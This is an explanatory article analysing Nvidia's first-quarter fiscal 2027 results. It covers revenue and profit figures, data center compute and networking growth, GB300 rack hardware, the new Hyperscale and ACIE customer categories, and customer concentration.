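# Nvidia's results for the first quarter of fiscal 2027: $81.6 billion in revenue

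## What does Nvidia sell, and what did it report on May 20, 2026?

Nvidia, of Santa Clara, California, is the largest seller of chips for data centers that develop and run artificial intelligence (AI). On May 20, 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $81.6 billion for the quarter that ended on April 26, a record for the company and 85% more than a year earlier. Data centers brought in $75.2 billion of that. Net income, the profit after all costs and taxes, was $58.3 billion. The company also forecast revenue of $91 billion for the following quarter, raised its quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 25 cents a share, and said its board had approved another $80 billion for share buybacks.

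Wall Street expected Nvidia's revenue to exceed a third of the semiconductor sector's sales that year (King, 2026, *Nvidia gets tepid reaction to forecast, boosts investor rewards*). Investors valued the company at about $5.4 trillion on the day of the results, up from $400 billion at the end of 2022 (Katanich, 2026, *Nvidia beats expectations again as AI boom drives revenue surge*). Nvidia passed the first quarter's record revenue in August, when it reported $96.2 billion (Nvidia, 2026), and it reported $115.8 billion in November.

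### From graphics chips to whole data centers

Nvidia was founded in 1993, and its first business was graphics for personal computers. A graphics processing unit (GPU) calculates the color of millions of points on a screen many times a second. The calculation for each point is simple and hardly depends on the others, so a GPU has many small cores that work at the same time. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, carries out its instructions mostly one after another. Morningstar's *Nvidia dominance continues* draws this contrast between parallel and serial processing and calls parallel processing a near-requirement for AI.

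The model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers in huge grids. Most of the multiplications can be done at the same time, like the calculations for the points on a screen. In training, developers repeatedly feed the model batches of examples and adjust its numbers slightly after each one. One chip would take far too long, so they divide the work among thousands. Inference is the later stage, in which the finished model answers users' queries. Reuters' *Nvidia forecasts revenue above estimates, announces $80 billion share buyback* (2026) describes it as a much larger market than training. A single answer takes little computation compared with a training run, but inference still requires many chips because a popular service must answer many people at once and the largest models do not fit in one chip's memory.

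When thousands of GPUs share a job, they have to exchange results constantly, and expensive GPUs sit idle while they wait for data. The cables and switches between them are therefore important, as is the software that divides up the work. Nvidia also makes networking products that join its GPUs into clusters, and Cuda software that developers use to program them. It designs CPUs to work alongside the GPUs and sells complete computer systems. One of the strongest sellers in the quarter was the GB300 NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which made up most of Nvidia's shipments at the time.

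During Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said, "Customers do not buy GPUs. They build AI factories." An AI factory is Nvidia's term for a data center that produces AI output. Kress argued that buyers should consider such a site's lifetime cost and output before the price of a GPU. That argument suits a company that sells expensive chips, but it does fit how some customers buy. Jensen Huang, the co-founder and chief executive, told analysts on the same call that many enterprises want a working system they can operate without having to build it, while others fit Nvidia's technology into data centers of their own design.

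### A fiscal year that runs ahead of the calendar

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January. Fiscal 2027 began on January 26, 2026 and ends on January 31, 2027, so nearly all of it falls in calendar 2026. The first quarter (Q1 FY27) covers the 13 weeks to April 26, 2026. The labels are easy to misread as calendar quarters. When Kress told analysts in May that the next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, would start shipping in "Q3", she meant the quarter from late July to late October.

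Nvidia's fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks instead of the usual 52. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, places the extra week in the fourth quarter, which will have 14. That adds almost 8% more selling time, which will somewhat inflate fourth-quarter revenue growth from both the previous quarter and the same quarter a year earlier. The first quarters of fiscal 2026 and 2027 both had 13 weeks, so their revenue can be compared without adjusting for length.

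Companies usually report growth in two ways. Yearly growth compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, which removes seasonal effects. Sequential growth compares it with the previous quarter and picks up changes sooner. Revenue can grow by one measure and shrink by the other. In February, Nvidia (2026) reported that gaming revenue had risen 47% from a year earlier but had fallen 13% from the previous quarter because shops and distributors were running down the stock they had built up for the holidays.

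In Q1 FY27, total revenue grew 85% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter. Four quarters of 20% growth would more than double revenue, so the latest quarter's growth was faster than the average pace over the year. Kress told analysts that revenue had risen for 14 quarters in a row and that the latest increase, $13.5 billion, was the company's largest in dollars.

### The results

| | Q1 FY27 (to Apr 26, 2026) | Q4 FY26 (to Jan 25, 2026) | Q1 FY26 (to Apr 27, 2025) | Sequential change | Yearly change |
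|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $81.6 billion | $68.1 billion | $44.1 billion | +20% | +85% |
| Gross margin, GAAP | 74.9% | 75.0% | 60.5% | −0.1 points | +14.4 points |
| Operating income, GAAP | $53.5 billion | $44.3 billion | $21.6 billion | +21% | +147% |
| Net income, GAAP | $58.3 billion | $43.0 billion | $18.8 billion | +36% | +211% |
| Net income, non-GAAP | $45.5 billion | $39.0 billion | $19.1 billion | +17% | +139% |
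| Earnings per share, GAAP | $2.39 | $1.76 | $0.76 | +36% | +214% |
| Earnings per share, non-GAAP | $1.87 | $1.59 | $0.78 | +18% | +140% |

Nvidia took in $81.6 billion and spent $20.5 billion on the chips, memory, assembly, testing and shipping for the products it sold. That left a gross profit of $61.2 billion. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Research, sales and administration cost another $7.6 billion, leaving operating income of $53.5 billion. Earnings per share are net income divided by the number of shares. Nvidia's figures are "diluted", which means they also count shares that employees may still receive under their pay plans.

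The low gross margin in the table for the first quarter of fiscal 2026 reflects a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase obligations on the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. That charge inflates year-over-year growth in every measure of profit. In the first quarter of fiscal 2027, net income was larger than operating income, which is unusual because a company normally pays interest and tax out of operating income. The difference came from $15.9 billion of gains on Nvidia's shares in other companies, mostly shares it had not sold.

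Those gains are the main reason the GAAP and non-GAAP lines differ. GAAP stands for generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US rules. Many companies also publish adjusted, non-GAAP figures, which leave out items that management thinks make periods hard to compare. Nvidia's exclude gains and losses on shareholdings, some acquisition costs, a few smaller items and the tax on all of these. Each company chooses its own exclusions, so one company's non-GAAP profit may not be comparable with another's.

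Nvidia changed how it calculates its non-GAAP figures this quarter. Until January, they also left out stock-based compensation, the shares it grants to employees as pay. From the first quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia counts those shares as a cost, which is the stricter treatment, and it recalculated earlier quarters to match. The recalculation raised non-GAAP operating expenses for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 from $5.1 billion to $6.7 billion and lowered earnings per share from $1.62 to $1.59. The new quarter's earnings of $1.87 per share are therefore up 18% on a like-for-like basis, not the 15% found by comparing them with the old $1.62.

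### The February forecast and the analysts' estimates

On February 25, Nvidia issued guidance (a company's own forecast for the coming quarter) of $78.0 billion in first-quarter revenue, plus or minus 2%. Newsquawk's *EARNINGS PRIMER* lists the range as $76.44 billion to $79.56 billion. Actual revenue was 4.6% above the midpoint and about $2.1 billion above the top of the range.

The rest of Nvidia's February forecast was almost exactly right. The company predicted a non-GAAP gross margin of 75.0%, which it matched, and non-GAAP operating expenses of about $7.5 billion, of which it spent $7.4 billion. Together, the February figures implied non-GAAP operating income of about $51 billion. The actual figure was $53.8 billion, and almost all of the difference came from higher sales than forecast.

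Consensus is the average of the forecasts that analysts at banks and research firms publish. Several data companies compile it, and their averages differ slightly because they survey different analysts. Associated Press' *Nvidia* (2026) reported that the ten analysts in the Zacks survey expected Q1 FY27 revenue of $78.75 billion. Reuters used the LSEG average of $78.86 billion, and Katanich used the FactSet average of $78.91 billion. Nvidia's revenue beat all three by $2.7 billion to $2.9 billion, or roughly 3.5%. Most of the difference came from data centers, where revenue was $75.2 billion and the LSEG analysts had expected $72.8 billion.

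Nvidia reported adjusted earnings of $1.87 a share, above analysts' average forecasts of $1.75 to $1.77. The GAAP figure of $2.39 a share isn't comparable with those forecasts, which were for adjusted earnings.

The size of the surprise depends on which analyst estimates are used. When Nvidia gave its forecast in February, analysts expected only $72.78 billion in revenue for the quarter. They then raised their estimates by about $6 billion, to just above the midpoint of the company's forecast, and the results in May exceeded those estimates by less than $3 billion. Investors therefore had much of the good news about the quarter three months before the results came out. Nvidia had also exceeded analysts' projections throughout the roughly three years since its chips became central to AI.

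### Where the figures come from

Nvidia publishes its results in several documents. The press release has the headline numbers, the forecast and condensed financial statements. In Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, Kress gives a reason for each change, often in half a sentence. The company attached both to its *Form 8-K* (2026), the form on which US companies report important events to the regulator. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), for an earlier quarter, specifies that the company "furnished" the equivalent documents and did not "file" them. A section of US securities law that makes companies liable for misleading statements in filed documents does not cover furnished ones.

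Nvidia held its conference call later the same afternoon. Management makes remarks and then takes questions, which Nvidia (2025), in its notice for an earlier call, limited to financial analysts and institutional investors. The call is useful for management's reasoning and longer-range predictions, but less reliable for exact numbers. For example, Kress gave the new dividend as 20 cents a share, and Huang corrected it to 25 cents in his first answer.

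The 10-Q is the fullest of the documents and the only one that Nvidia files. It also contains notes to the accounts, the largest customers' shares of revenue, the company's commitments and its description of the risks.

All the quarterly figures in these documents are unaudited, meaning no outside accounting firm has given a formal opinion on them. Auditors examine the accounts once a year, and the only audited numbers behind the 10-Q are those for January 25, 2026, which Nvidia used for its opening balance sheet. "Unaudited" does not mean "provisional", and Nvidia repeated the first-quarter revenue, margins and profit unchanged when it published its second-quarter results in August.

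### Edge Computing

In the May report, Nvidia began dividing its revenue into two parts, Data Center and Edge Computing. Edge Computing covers devices outside data centers: PCs, game consoles, workstations, cars, robots, and base stations for mobile networks. It brought in $6.4 billion, up 29% from a year earlier and 10% from the previous quarter. Its share of total revenue fell over the year from about 11% to less than 8% because data center sales grew much faster.

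Workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers and designers use, accounted for much of the rise. A worldwide shortage of memory chips had pushed up the price of memory and of finished computers, and Kress told analysts that consumer PC demand "fell modestly" as a result. In February Nvidia still gave separate fourth-quarter figures for gaming ($3.7 billion), professional visualization, which includes workstations ($1.3 billion), and automotive ($604 million). The new category merges them, which makes the size of the consumer decline hard to check because growth in one business can offset a fall in another.

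Edge Computing revenue is also easy to confuse with two other figures. One is the revenue of Graphics, a segment in the 10-Q that Nvidia defines differently, which grew 58% from a year earlier to $7.1 billion. The other is revenue from "physical AI", such as robots and self-driving cars, which Kress put at more than $9 billion over the past 12 months on Nvidia's call. Automotive revenue was only $2.3 billion in all of fiscal 2026, so much of the $9 billion probably came from data center equipment that customers use to train such machines.

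The category kept growing after May, reaching $7.2 billion in the second quarter. It grew to $8.2 billion in the third quarter, 42% more than a year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. But the category's share of Nvidia's revenue slipped further, to about 7%.

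## What produced $75.2 billion of data center revenue?

Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose by $37.6 billion from a year earlier, and data center products accounted for $36.1 billion of that increase, or about 96%. Nvidia divides these products into compute, which covers GPUs and the CPUs and systems that go with them, and networking, which covers the equipment that lets them exchange data. Nvidia reported $60.4 billion of compute revenue, up 77% from a year earlier, and $14.8 billion of networking revenue, up 199%.

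| | Q1 FY27 | Q4 FY26 | Q1 FY26 | Yearly growth | Share of the yearly increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $60.4 billion | $51.3 billion | $34.2 billion | +77% | 73% |
| Networking | $14.8 billion | $11.0 billion | $5.0 billion | +199% | 27% |
| All data center | $75.2 billion | $62.3 billion | $39.1 billion | +92% | 100% |

The year-earlier split comes from the results that Nvidia (2025) published in May 2025, and the fourth-quarter split comes from CRN's *Nvidia Hits Record Quarterly Growth, Says It's The 'World's Largest Networking Business'*.

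Compute contributed about $26 billion of the year-over-year increase in data center revenue, and networking about $10 billion. But networking's share of data center revenue rose from an eighth to a fifth in one year, and the shift began earlier. ServeTheHome calculated that compute's share fell from 91.5% to 82.4% between the fourth quarters of fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. Compute grew more slowly than networking partly because its year-earlier revenue included $4.6 billion of chips for China, which Nvidia had since stopped shipping.

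Analysts' estimates were also furthest off for networking. They had expected $12.7 billion from networking and $73.5 billion from data centers as a whole, according to Fortune (2026). Networking revenue beat its estimate by $2.1 billion, while total data center revenue beat its estimate by only $1.7 billion, so compute revenue seems to have been slightly lower than analysts expected. This comparison is rough because the two average estimates may not cover the same analysts.

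Data center revenue by product may become harder to track. Nvidia gave this split in May "under the previous sub-markets", and the revenue tables in its 10-Q divide data center sales only by type of customer. The 10-Q reports revenue of $74.6 billion for a segment called Compute & Networking, but that segment also includes products for cars.

### Inside a GB300 rack

The GB300 NVL72 rack, which Nvidia singled out in the quarter, works as one machine. The "G" in its name stands for Nvidia's Grace CPU, and "B300" is the second version of its Blackwell GPU, also marketed as Blackwell Ultra. "NVL72" means that NVLink, Nvidia's own connection technology, connects the rack's 72 GPUs. According to Nvidia, each rack also has 36 CPUs and is fully liquid-cooled. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, 50% more than the first Blackwell version.

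Even that isn't enough for the largest models. A model made up of a trillion numbers takes up 500 gigabytes at half a byte per number, the most compact format in the rack's specifications, and the system needs more memory to keep track of every user's conversation. Operators often spread a model over many more GPUs than it needs to fit, because more chips working on an answer can produce it faster. The GPUs then have to swap results many times for every word of the answer.

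NVLink carries these exchanges. In the DGX GB300, Nvidia's own-brand version of the rack, nine switch units connect the GPUs. The whole NVLink system can move 130 terabytes a second, or about 1.8 terabytes for each GPU. Each GPU's connection out of the rack carries 800 gigabits, or 0.1 terabytes, a second. NVLink figures conventionally add up traffic in both directions. Counted one way, the links inside the rack are about nine times as fast as those leading out of it, so programmers try to keep the heaviest exchanges inside the rack.

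Nvidia advertises up to 50 times the "AI factory output" of its Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell. To get that figure, Nvidia multiplied a tenfold gain in the speed each user sees by a fivefold gain in output per megawatt, so it doesn't mean 50 times as many answers from the same electricity. Nvidia labels the performance as projected, and it compares the new rack using 4-bit numbers with the older H100 chip using 8-bit numbers, which take more work to process.

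### InfiniBand and Spectrum-X between the racks

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs fills about 1,400 such racks, and training a large model requires all the GPUs to stay synchronized. Network cards send data out of each rack, and layers of switches route it to its destination. Nvidia sells two technologies for this networking.

InfiniBand became established in supercomputing. It became an Nvidia product when the company bought Mellanox, a network equipment maker, in fiscal 2021. Ethernet is the common standard that connects offices and ordinary data centers. Most network engineers know it, and many manufacturers make the equipment, so buyers have more choice of supplier. But conventional Ethernet switches discard data when traffic backs up, and the sender has to transmit it again. In training, one late message can hold up thousands of GPUs, though a delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters when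 a web page loads. Spectrum-X is Nvidia's attempt to fix this while keeping the Ethernet standard. It combines Nvidia's Ethernet switches with its BlueField network processors and its cables so that the parts can manage traffic together.

Kress told analysts that InfiniBand revenue had more than quadrupled over the year and attributed this to a new generation of the technology called XDR. *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026), by the market research firm Dell'Oro Group, also reports a large increase, with InfiniBand sales in AI clusters more than tripling in the first calendar quarter, helped by new switches that shipped with Blackwell Ultra. Dell'Oro's multiple may be lower because the firm tracks switches and uses calendar quarters. Ethernet switch sales in AI clusters more than doubled in the same quarter and still made up about two thirds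 of the total.

### Why networking grew faster than chips

Nvidia's networking revenue rose from 14.5 cents per dollar of compute revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 to 24.5 cents a year later. One cause is that large clusters need more switching per GPU than small ones.

A single 64-port switch can connect 64 GPUs, using one port for each. To connect more, engineers add a second layer of switches. Each switch in the lower layer then uses 32 ports for GPUs and 32 for the switches above, and the network can connect 2,048 GPUs without slowing any of them down. That takes 96 switches with 6,144 ports, or three ports per GPU. A third layer raises the limit to 65,536 GPUs but requires five ports per GPU. Spending on switches per GPU therefore rises in steps as clusters grow, even if the price of a switch stays the same. Operators can reduce the effect by using bigger switches or accepting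 slower links between distant racks.

Adding a third layer of switches probably wasn't enough by itself to triple Nvidia's networking revenue. Going from two layers to three raises the number of ports per GPU by two thirds, about as much as networking revenue rose relative to compute. For the extra layer to explain that whole rise, nearly every customer would have had to add one in the same year, and switches between racks would have to make up nearly all of Nvidia's networking sales.

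Nvidia's networking revenue also includes NVLink, which connects the GPUs inside a rack. A customer who buys a rack from Nvidia therefore adds to that revenue even if it buys every switch outside the rack from a rival. In May 2025 Nvidia attributed networking growth partly to the NVLink equipment in its GB200 racks, the predecessors of the GB300, and it listed NVLink again among the reasons for growth in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026. Older Nvidia servers typically joined eight GPUs and needed much less of this equipment, so the move to 72-GPU racks raised networking sales per GPU whether or not clusters got bigger.

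Some customers also bought network equipment for GPUs they already had. Dell'Oro's Sameh Boujelbene thinks upgrades of existing clusters accounted for a significant portion of the InfiniBand demand. Such sales raise networking revenue without a GPU sale in the same quarter, and they can stop once customers have upgraded their older clusters.

Networking did not outgrow data center revenue as a whole in the second quarter of fiscal 2027. Nvidia reported that both grew 18% from the previous quarter. Total data center revenue reached $89.0 billion, and networking made up about a fifth of it.

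### The claim about Ethernet

On the May call, Kress described Spectrum-X as "now larger than all Ethernet network peers combined". She didn't define the market or the measure, and the outside figures for switches don't support her claim.

IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of data center Ethernet switch revenue at 21.5% in the first calendar quarter, or $2.1 billion, just ahead of Arista Networks at 20.7%. Nvidia had already ranked first in the second quarter of 2025, when IDC (2025) estimated its share at 25.9%, so its share had not risen steadily.

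IDC's figures include switches for ordinary data center work, where Nvidia has less to offer. Dell'Oro counts only switches in AI clusters, which should suit Nvidia better, but Nvidia still ranked second by that count in the first quarter, close behind Celestica, a Canadian contract manufacturer. Celestica kept its lead in the second quarter, according to Dell'Oro Group (2026). Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026) puts the two companies' combined share for 2025 at nearly 50%, so Nvidia's own share was well below half.

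Kress may have meant something broader than switches. Spectrum-X also includes network processors and cables, and including them would give a total above IDC's $2.1 billion. Nobody can check her claim without a definition. The safer conclusion is that Nvidia had become one of the two or three largest sellers of Ethernet switches for AI, a market where it had little presence a few years earlier. By IDC's estimate, these switches made up only about a seventh of the $14.8 billion in networking revenue, although IDC's quarter ended almost four weeks before Nvidia's.

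### The Blackwell 300 ramp

Nvidia said a main driver of data center growth was the "ramp" of its Blackwell 300 products, the increase from first shipments to full volume. Compute revenue rose by about $9 billion from the previous quarter. Kress said that demand for the GB300 NVL72 was particularly strong among developers of the most advanced models and the largest cloud companies, and that their deployments were the fastest product ramp in Nvidia's history.

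It isn't clear which product holds this record. Kress mentioned the GB300 and then the total number of Blackwell GPUs customers had installed, a count that includes the first version. Joshua Buchalter, an analyst at TD Cowen, took Kress to mean the GB300 and asked whether the next generation would climb as steeply. Kress answered without correcting him. Nvidia attached no sales figure to the record. It had used the same phrase a year earlier for Blackwell gaming products, and by November 2026 it was using it for Vera Rubin, which brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*.

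There is better evidence that Blackwell 300 had come to dominate Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the B300 alone accounted for most of the AI computing capacity Nvidia was selling. Because a B300 does more calculations than an older chip, it could pass half of capacity before it passed half of the chips sold. The estimate is also not fully independent of Nvidia, because Epoch AI bases it on Nvidia's own revenue and statements, together with reported or estimated chip prices, according to its *Methodology*.

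Kress described several deployments of Nvidia's chips. She called Microsoft's Fairwater the world's most powerful AI data center and said it had opened ahead of schedule with hundreds of thousands of Blackwell GPUs. She said OpenAI had trained and was running GPT-5.5, which launched in April, on Blackwell. She also said Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would add more than a million GPUs "starting this year".

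GPUs that were already running at Fairwater, or that had trained a model released in April, must have left Nvidia's suppliers some time before, so Nvidia may have booked the revenue from many of them in earlier quarters. The AWS figure is a plan that includes Rubin chips, which had not yet started shipping, so most of that revenue was still to come.

### Why customers wanted more computing

Kress gave two reasons for the demand. The largest internet companies were moving established services such as search, advertising and recommendations from CPUs to GPUs, and customers of all kinds were adopting products built on AI from the start.

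Internet companies long ran the software that ranks search results or picks advertisements mainly on CPUs. As they replace hand-built rules and simpler statistics with neural networks, more of the work becomes parallel multiplication, which GPUs do well. This demand matters to Nvidia because it doesn't depend on whether people pay for chatbots. Picking better advertisements earns money in an existing business. Huang told analysts that Nvidia helps large cloud companies speed up data processing and machine learning, separately from the AI services they run and the GPUs they rent out.

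Nvidia didn't quantify the shift, and it reports revenue by customer and product, not by use. An estimate by Epoch AI is consistent with a large amount of such work. At the end of 2025, the world had AI chips in operation equal to about 16 million H100s. Specialist model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had a small fraction of them, while Google and Meta had much more. Epoch's author guesses that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used slightly under half of Google's total. The rest could have served search and advertising, but also Google's cloud customers. The estimate covers every maker's chips, including those Google designs for itself, so it can't show how many of Nvidia's GPUs do this work.

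Kress's other reason is that each request now takes more computing. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generating each token takes another pass through the model. Early chatbots answered straight away, but a reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps that the user may never see. If it writes 4,000 tokens of these steps before a 400-token answer, it generates 11 times as much text as it would for the answer alone.

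Agents add to this. An agent is a model with software around it that lets it carry out a task over many steps, for example by reading files, changing a program and running tests. The model processes the result of each step and generates the next one, so one instruction from a person can lead to dozens of requests. Huang said agents also start other agents, each of which needs its own inference. He said the model's "thinking" runs on GPUs, while the surrounding software and most of its tools run on CPUs, so Nvidia expected agents to raise sales of both.

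Huang said "Demand has gone parabolic" and argued that model developers were racing to produce more tokens because tokens had become profitable. Kress credited the quarter's growth to an upturn in demand for inference and pointed to rapid growth at Anthropic and OpenAI, including use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The explanation makes sense, since longer reasoning and more steps take more computing. But outsiders have to take Nvidia's word for how much of the $60.4 billion went to inference, because customers can use the same GPUs for training one week and inference the next.

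Other suppliers' sales confirm that data center construction was booming. IDC found that the market for data center Ethernet switches grew 61% from a year earlier to $10.0 billion in the first calendar quarter, and attributed the growth to AI training and inference. Cisco's data center switch revenue rose 43%. These suppliers compete with Nvidia in networking, so Nvidia's accounting or marketing can't explain their growth.

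Kress also said the price of renting an H100 had risen 20% since the start of the year, and the price of renting the even older A100 had risen nearly 15%. Rents for old chips normally fall as faster ones arrive, so a rise probably means customers are short of computing power and will pay for whatever they can get. Kress didn't name the source of the prices, and rents can vary a good deal by provider and contract length.

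### The cost of a token

Nvidia bases the case for its own products on the cost of producing a token. Kress claimed that Blackwell systems had the lowest cost per token in the industry, and cited MLPerf, a set of standard speed tests run by an industry consortium. She said Nvidia won every test in the latest inference round. She also said the GB300 was processing 2.7 times as much as six months earlier, at a 60% lower cost per token.

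Those two figures measure the same gain. If a rack costs the same to own and run but produces 2.7 times as many tokens, the cost per token falls by 63%. Since the hardware was the same, the gain must have come mostly from software, and customers who had already bought the rack could benefit too. This supports Nvidia's argument that buyers should consider more than the purchase price. But a speed test can't establish which option is cheapest, because that depends on what each customer pays for chips and electricity and how heavily it uses the chips. A cloud company that designs its own chips also doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin.

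Cheaper tokens could have reduced Nvidia's sales, because a customer needs fewer GPUs to do the same work. Huang's argument depends on customers using far more tokens in response, and this quarter they evidently bought more equipment despite the efficiency gains. Supply and construction may have limited their purchases more than cost did. In its 10-Q, Nvidia warned that shortages of data centers, energy or capital could delay customers' projects, and that smaller companies might struggle to borrow enough. Dell'Oro, in its report on the second calendar quarter, expected supply to limit sales of AI network switches for at least another one to two years.

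## Who were the buyers, and how concentrated were they?

About half of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter came from a few giant cloud and internet companies. The rest came from customers that included companies renting out GPUs, manufacturers and governments. Nvidia first published this split in May, and Kress said the results showed a "diverse and growing" customer base. But Nvidia also disclosed in its 10-Q that three unnamed customers accounted for 54% of revenue. Both can be true because the companies that pay Nvidia often buy on behalf of others.

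### Hyperscale and ACIE

Nvidia used to divide data center revenue into compute and networking. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* gives that split for the quarter that ended in October 2025. Investors could see what data centers were buying, but not which kinds of companies were buying it.

The new framework divides data center revenue by type of customer. Hyperscale covers public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. Nvidia doesn't publish a list, but the description fits Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. ACIE stands for AI clouds, industrial and enterprise, and covers everyone else who runs Nvidia's chips in a data center. Nvidia recalculated its earlier results to match and posted nine quarters of them on its website.

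Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked on Nvidia's May call why the company had made the change. Huang answered that he wanted investors to understand the business better. He said the groups use different software and Nvidia has to sell to them in different ways. He called hyperscale the easiest because "there are only five or six of them", and put the rest of the market at some 250,000 companies.

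The split also supports Huang's argument that Nvidia should grow faster than the hyperscalers' capital spending, which many investors treat as a limit on its sales. In reply to a question from Ben Reitzes of Melius Research, Huang said that ACIE customers spend money that isn't in the hyperscalers' budgets, and that few of them could design their own chips.

AI clouds, also called neoclouds, are companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI computing. Huang confirmed to Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein that they are in ACIE, which had been unclear because they do much the same thing as a public cloud. ACIE also includes sovereign projects, in which governments or state-backed companies build AI computing for their own countries.

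The categories therefore depend on who runs the equipment, who may not be the one using it. Nvidia's sale counts as Hyperscale if Anthropic rents the GPUs from Amazon, but as ACIE if Anthropic rents them from CoreWeave. Hyperscalers also rent from AI clouds. In its 10-Q for the following quarter, Nvidia (2026) listed such rentals among the causes of ACIE's growth, so some ACIE revenue reflects demand from hyperscalers.

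### Which group was growing faster?

| | Q1 FY27 | Q4 FY26 | Q1 FY26 | Sequential growth | Yearly growth | Share of sequential increase | Share of yearly increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | $37.9 billion | $33.8 billion | $17.6 billion | +12% | +115% | 31% | 56% |
| ACIE | $37.4 billion | $28.5 billion | $21.5 billion | +31% | +74% | 69% | 44% |
| All data center | $75.2 billion | $62.3 billion | $39.1 billion | +21% | +92% | 100% | 100% |

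Huang told analysts he expected ACIE to grow faster than Hyperscale and eventually become the larger of the two. ACIE accounted for $8.9 billion of the $12.9 billion increase in data center revenue since the previous quarter, which fits that forecast.

Over the full year, though, Hyperscale grew much faster. ACIE had been the larger category a year earlier, with 55% of data center revenue, but lost that lead. It grew about 32% over the three quarters to January and almost as much in the quarter to April alone, so Huang's forecast in May was based on one strong quarter.

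He explained the slow start by saying that consumer services can use AI that makes mistakes, as long as it improves the service overall. A factory or a bank needs AI that is capable and safe enough to do productive work, so he expected industry to adopt it later. This is plausible, but it applies better to industrial companies than to AI clouds, which also rent to AI developers and start-ups.

The yearly comparison is uncertain because Nvidia didn't disclose how it divided the year-earlier $4.6 billion of chips for China between the two categories. If all of it was in ACIE, the rest of ACIE grew about 121%, slightly faster than Hyperscale. If all of it was in Hyperscale, the rest of Hyperscale outgrew ACIE by more than the table shows.

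### One company's move

Three months later, Nvidia moved a single company from ACIE to Hyperscale, citing a change in its business model, and recalculated the earlier quarters. Hyperscale revenue for Q1 FY27 became $43.1 billion and ACIE revenue $32.2 billion. That company had therefore accounted for about $5.2 billion, or 14% of the ACIE revenue Nvidia originally reported.

The move also changed the growth rates. Subtracting the second quarter of fiscal 2026 from the half-year totals in the August filing gives revised year-earlier figures of $22.3 billion for Hyperscale and $16.9 billion for ACIE, which means Hyperscale grew 93% over the year and ACIE 91%. In the May figures, the two rates had differed by 41 percentage points, nearly all because of how Nvidia had classified one customer whose purchases had hardly grown.

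That fits poorly with Huang's description of ACIE as a market of "hundreds, thousands of companies". A year earlier, this one company had made up more than a fifth of the category.

Nvidia didn't name the company. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management thinks it was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the business behind the Grok chatbot, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight*. SpaceX had been renting spare GPU capacity to Anthropic and Google, an investment executive told Mint's *SpaceX’s Nvidia tie-up signals AI spending is moving beyond hyperscalers, expert says*, and renting out capacity would count as a change in business model. But Munster put SpaceX at about 3% of Nvidia's first-quarter revenue, or $2.4 billion, which is less than half the amount that moved, so either his estimate was too low or the company wasn't SpaceX.

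Later results have mostly supported Huang's view. In the second quarter, ACIE revenue grew 25% from the previous quarter and 138% from a year earlier, while Hyperscale revenue grew 13% and 102%. Tom's Hardware reported that in the third quarter ACIE's year-over-year growth reached 195% while Hyperscale's slowed to 71%. Part of that gap came from a low base, because revised ACIE revenue had stayed at $16 billion to $17 billion through the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. But Hyperscale grew faster than ACIE from the second quarter to the third, 23% against 18%, and ACIE's share of data center revenue fell from 45% to 44%.

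Kress continued to stress how varied demand was, citing an "expanding and diverse set of growth opportunities" on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from* (Estrada, 2026) reported her claim that customers other than the hyperscalers supplied about half of data center business. That was a fair description of the May figures, but by August, after the reclassification, 45% was more accurate.

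### AI clouds and sovereign customers

Kress said AI cloud revenue had more than tripled over the year. ACIE as a whole grew 74% on the figures she presented, so the rest of the category must have grown more slowly than that. How much more slowly depends on AI cloud revenue a year earlier, which she didn't disclose. If it was $5 billion, it would now be at least $15 billion, and the rest of ACIE would have grown by about a third at most. If it was $8 billion, AI clouds would account for ACIE's entire increase.

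A large part of ACIE's growth so far came from firms that rent GPUs to others, while Huang's long-term case is about factories, laboratories and ordinary companies installing their own AI systems. Kress also said that the number of partner data centers larger than 10 megawatts had nearly doubled in a year, to more than 80. That is still a small number beside the 250,000 companies Huang described.

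Kress said sovereign revenue rose more than 80% and nearly 40 countries now had Nvidia AI infrastructure, but she gave no dollar amount. Data center revenue as a whole grew 92%, so sovereign customers' share of it fell slightly unless their spending grew at least as fast.

Nvidia's geographic figures don't help check this, because they are based on where the direct customer has its headquarters. On that measure, US companies accounted for 78% of revenue, up from 58% a year earlier. When a government in Europe or the Gulf buys racks from an American server maker, Nvidia's sale counts toward the US figure.

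### Three customers and $44 billion

US accounting rules require companies to disclose any customer that brings in at least 10% of revenue. Nvidia had three in the quarter, at 21%, 17% and 16%, or about $17 billion, $14 billion and $13 billion. Together the three bought $44 billion of products, as much as all of Nvidia's customers bought in the same quarter a year earlier.

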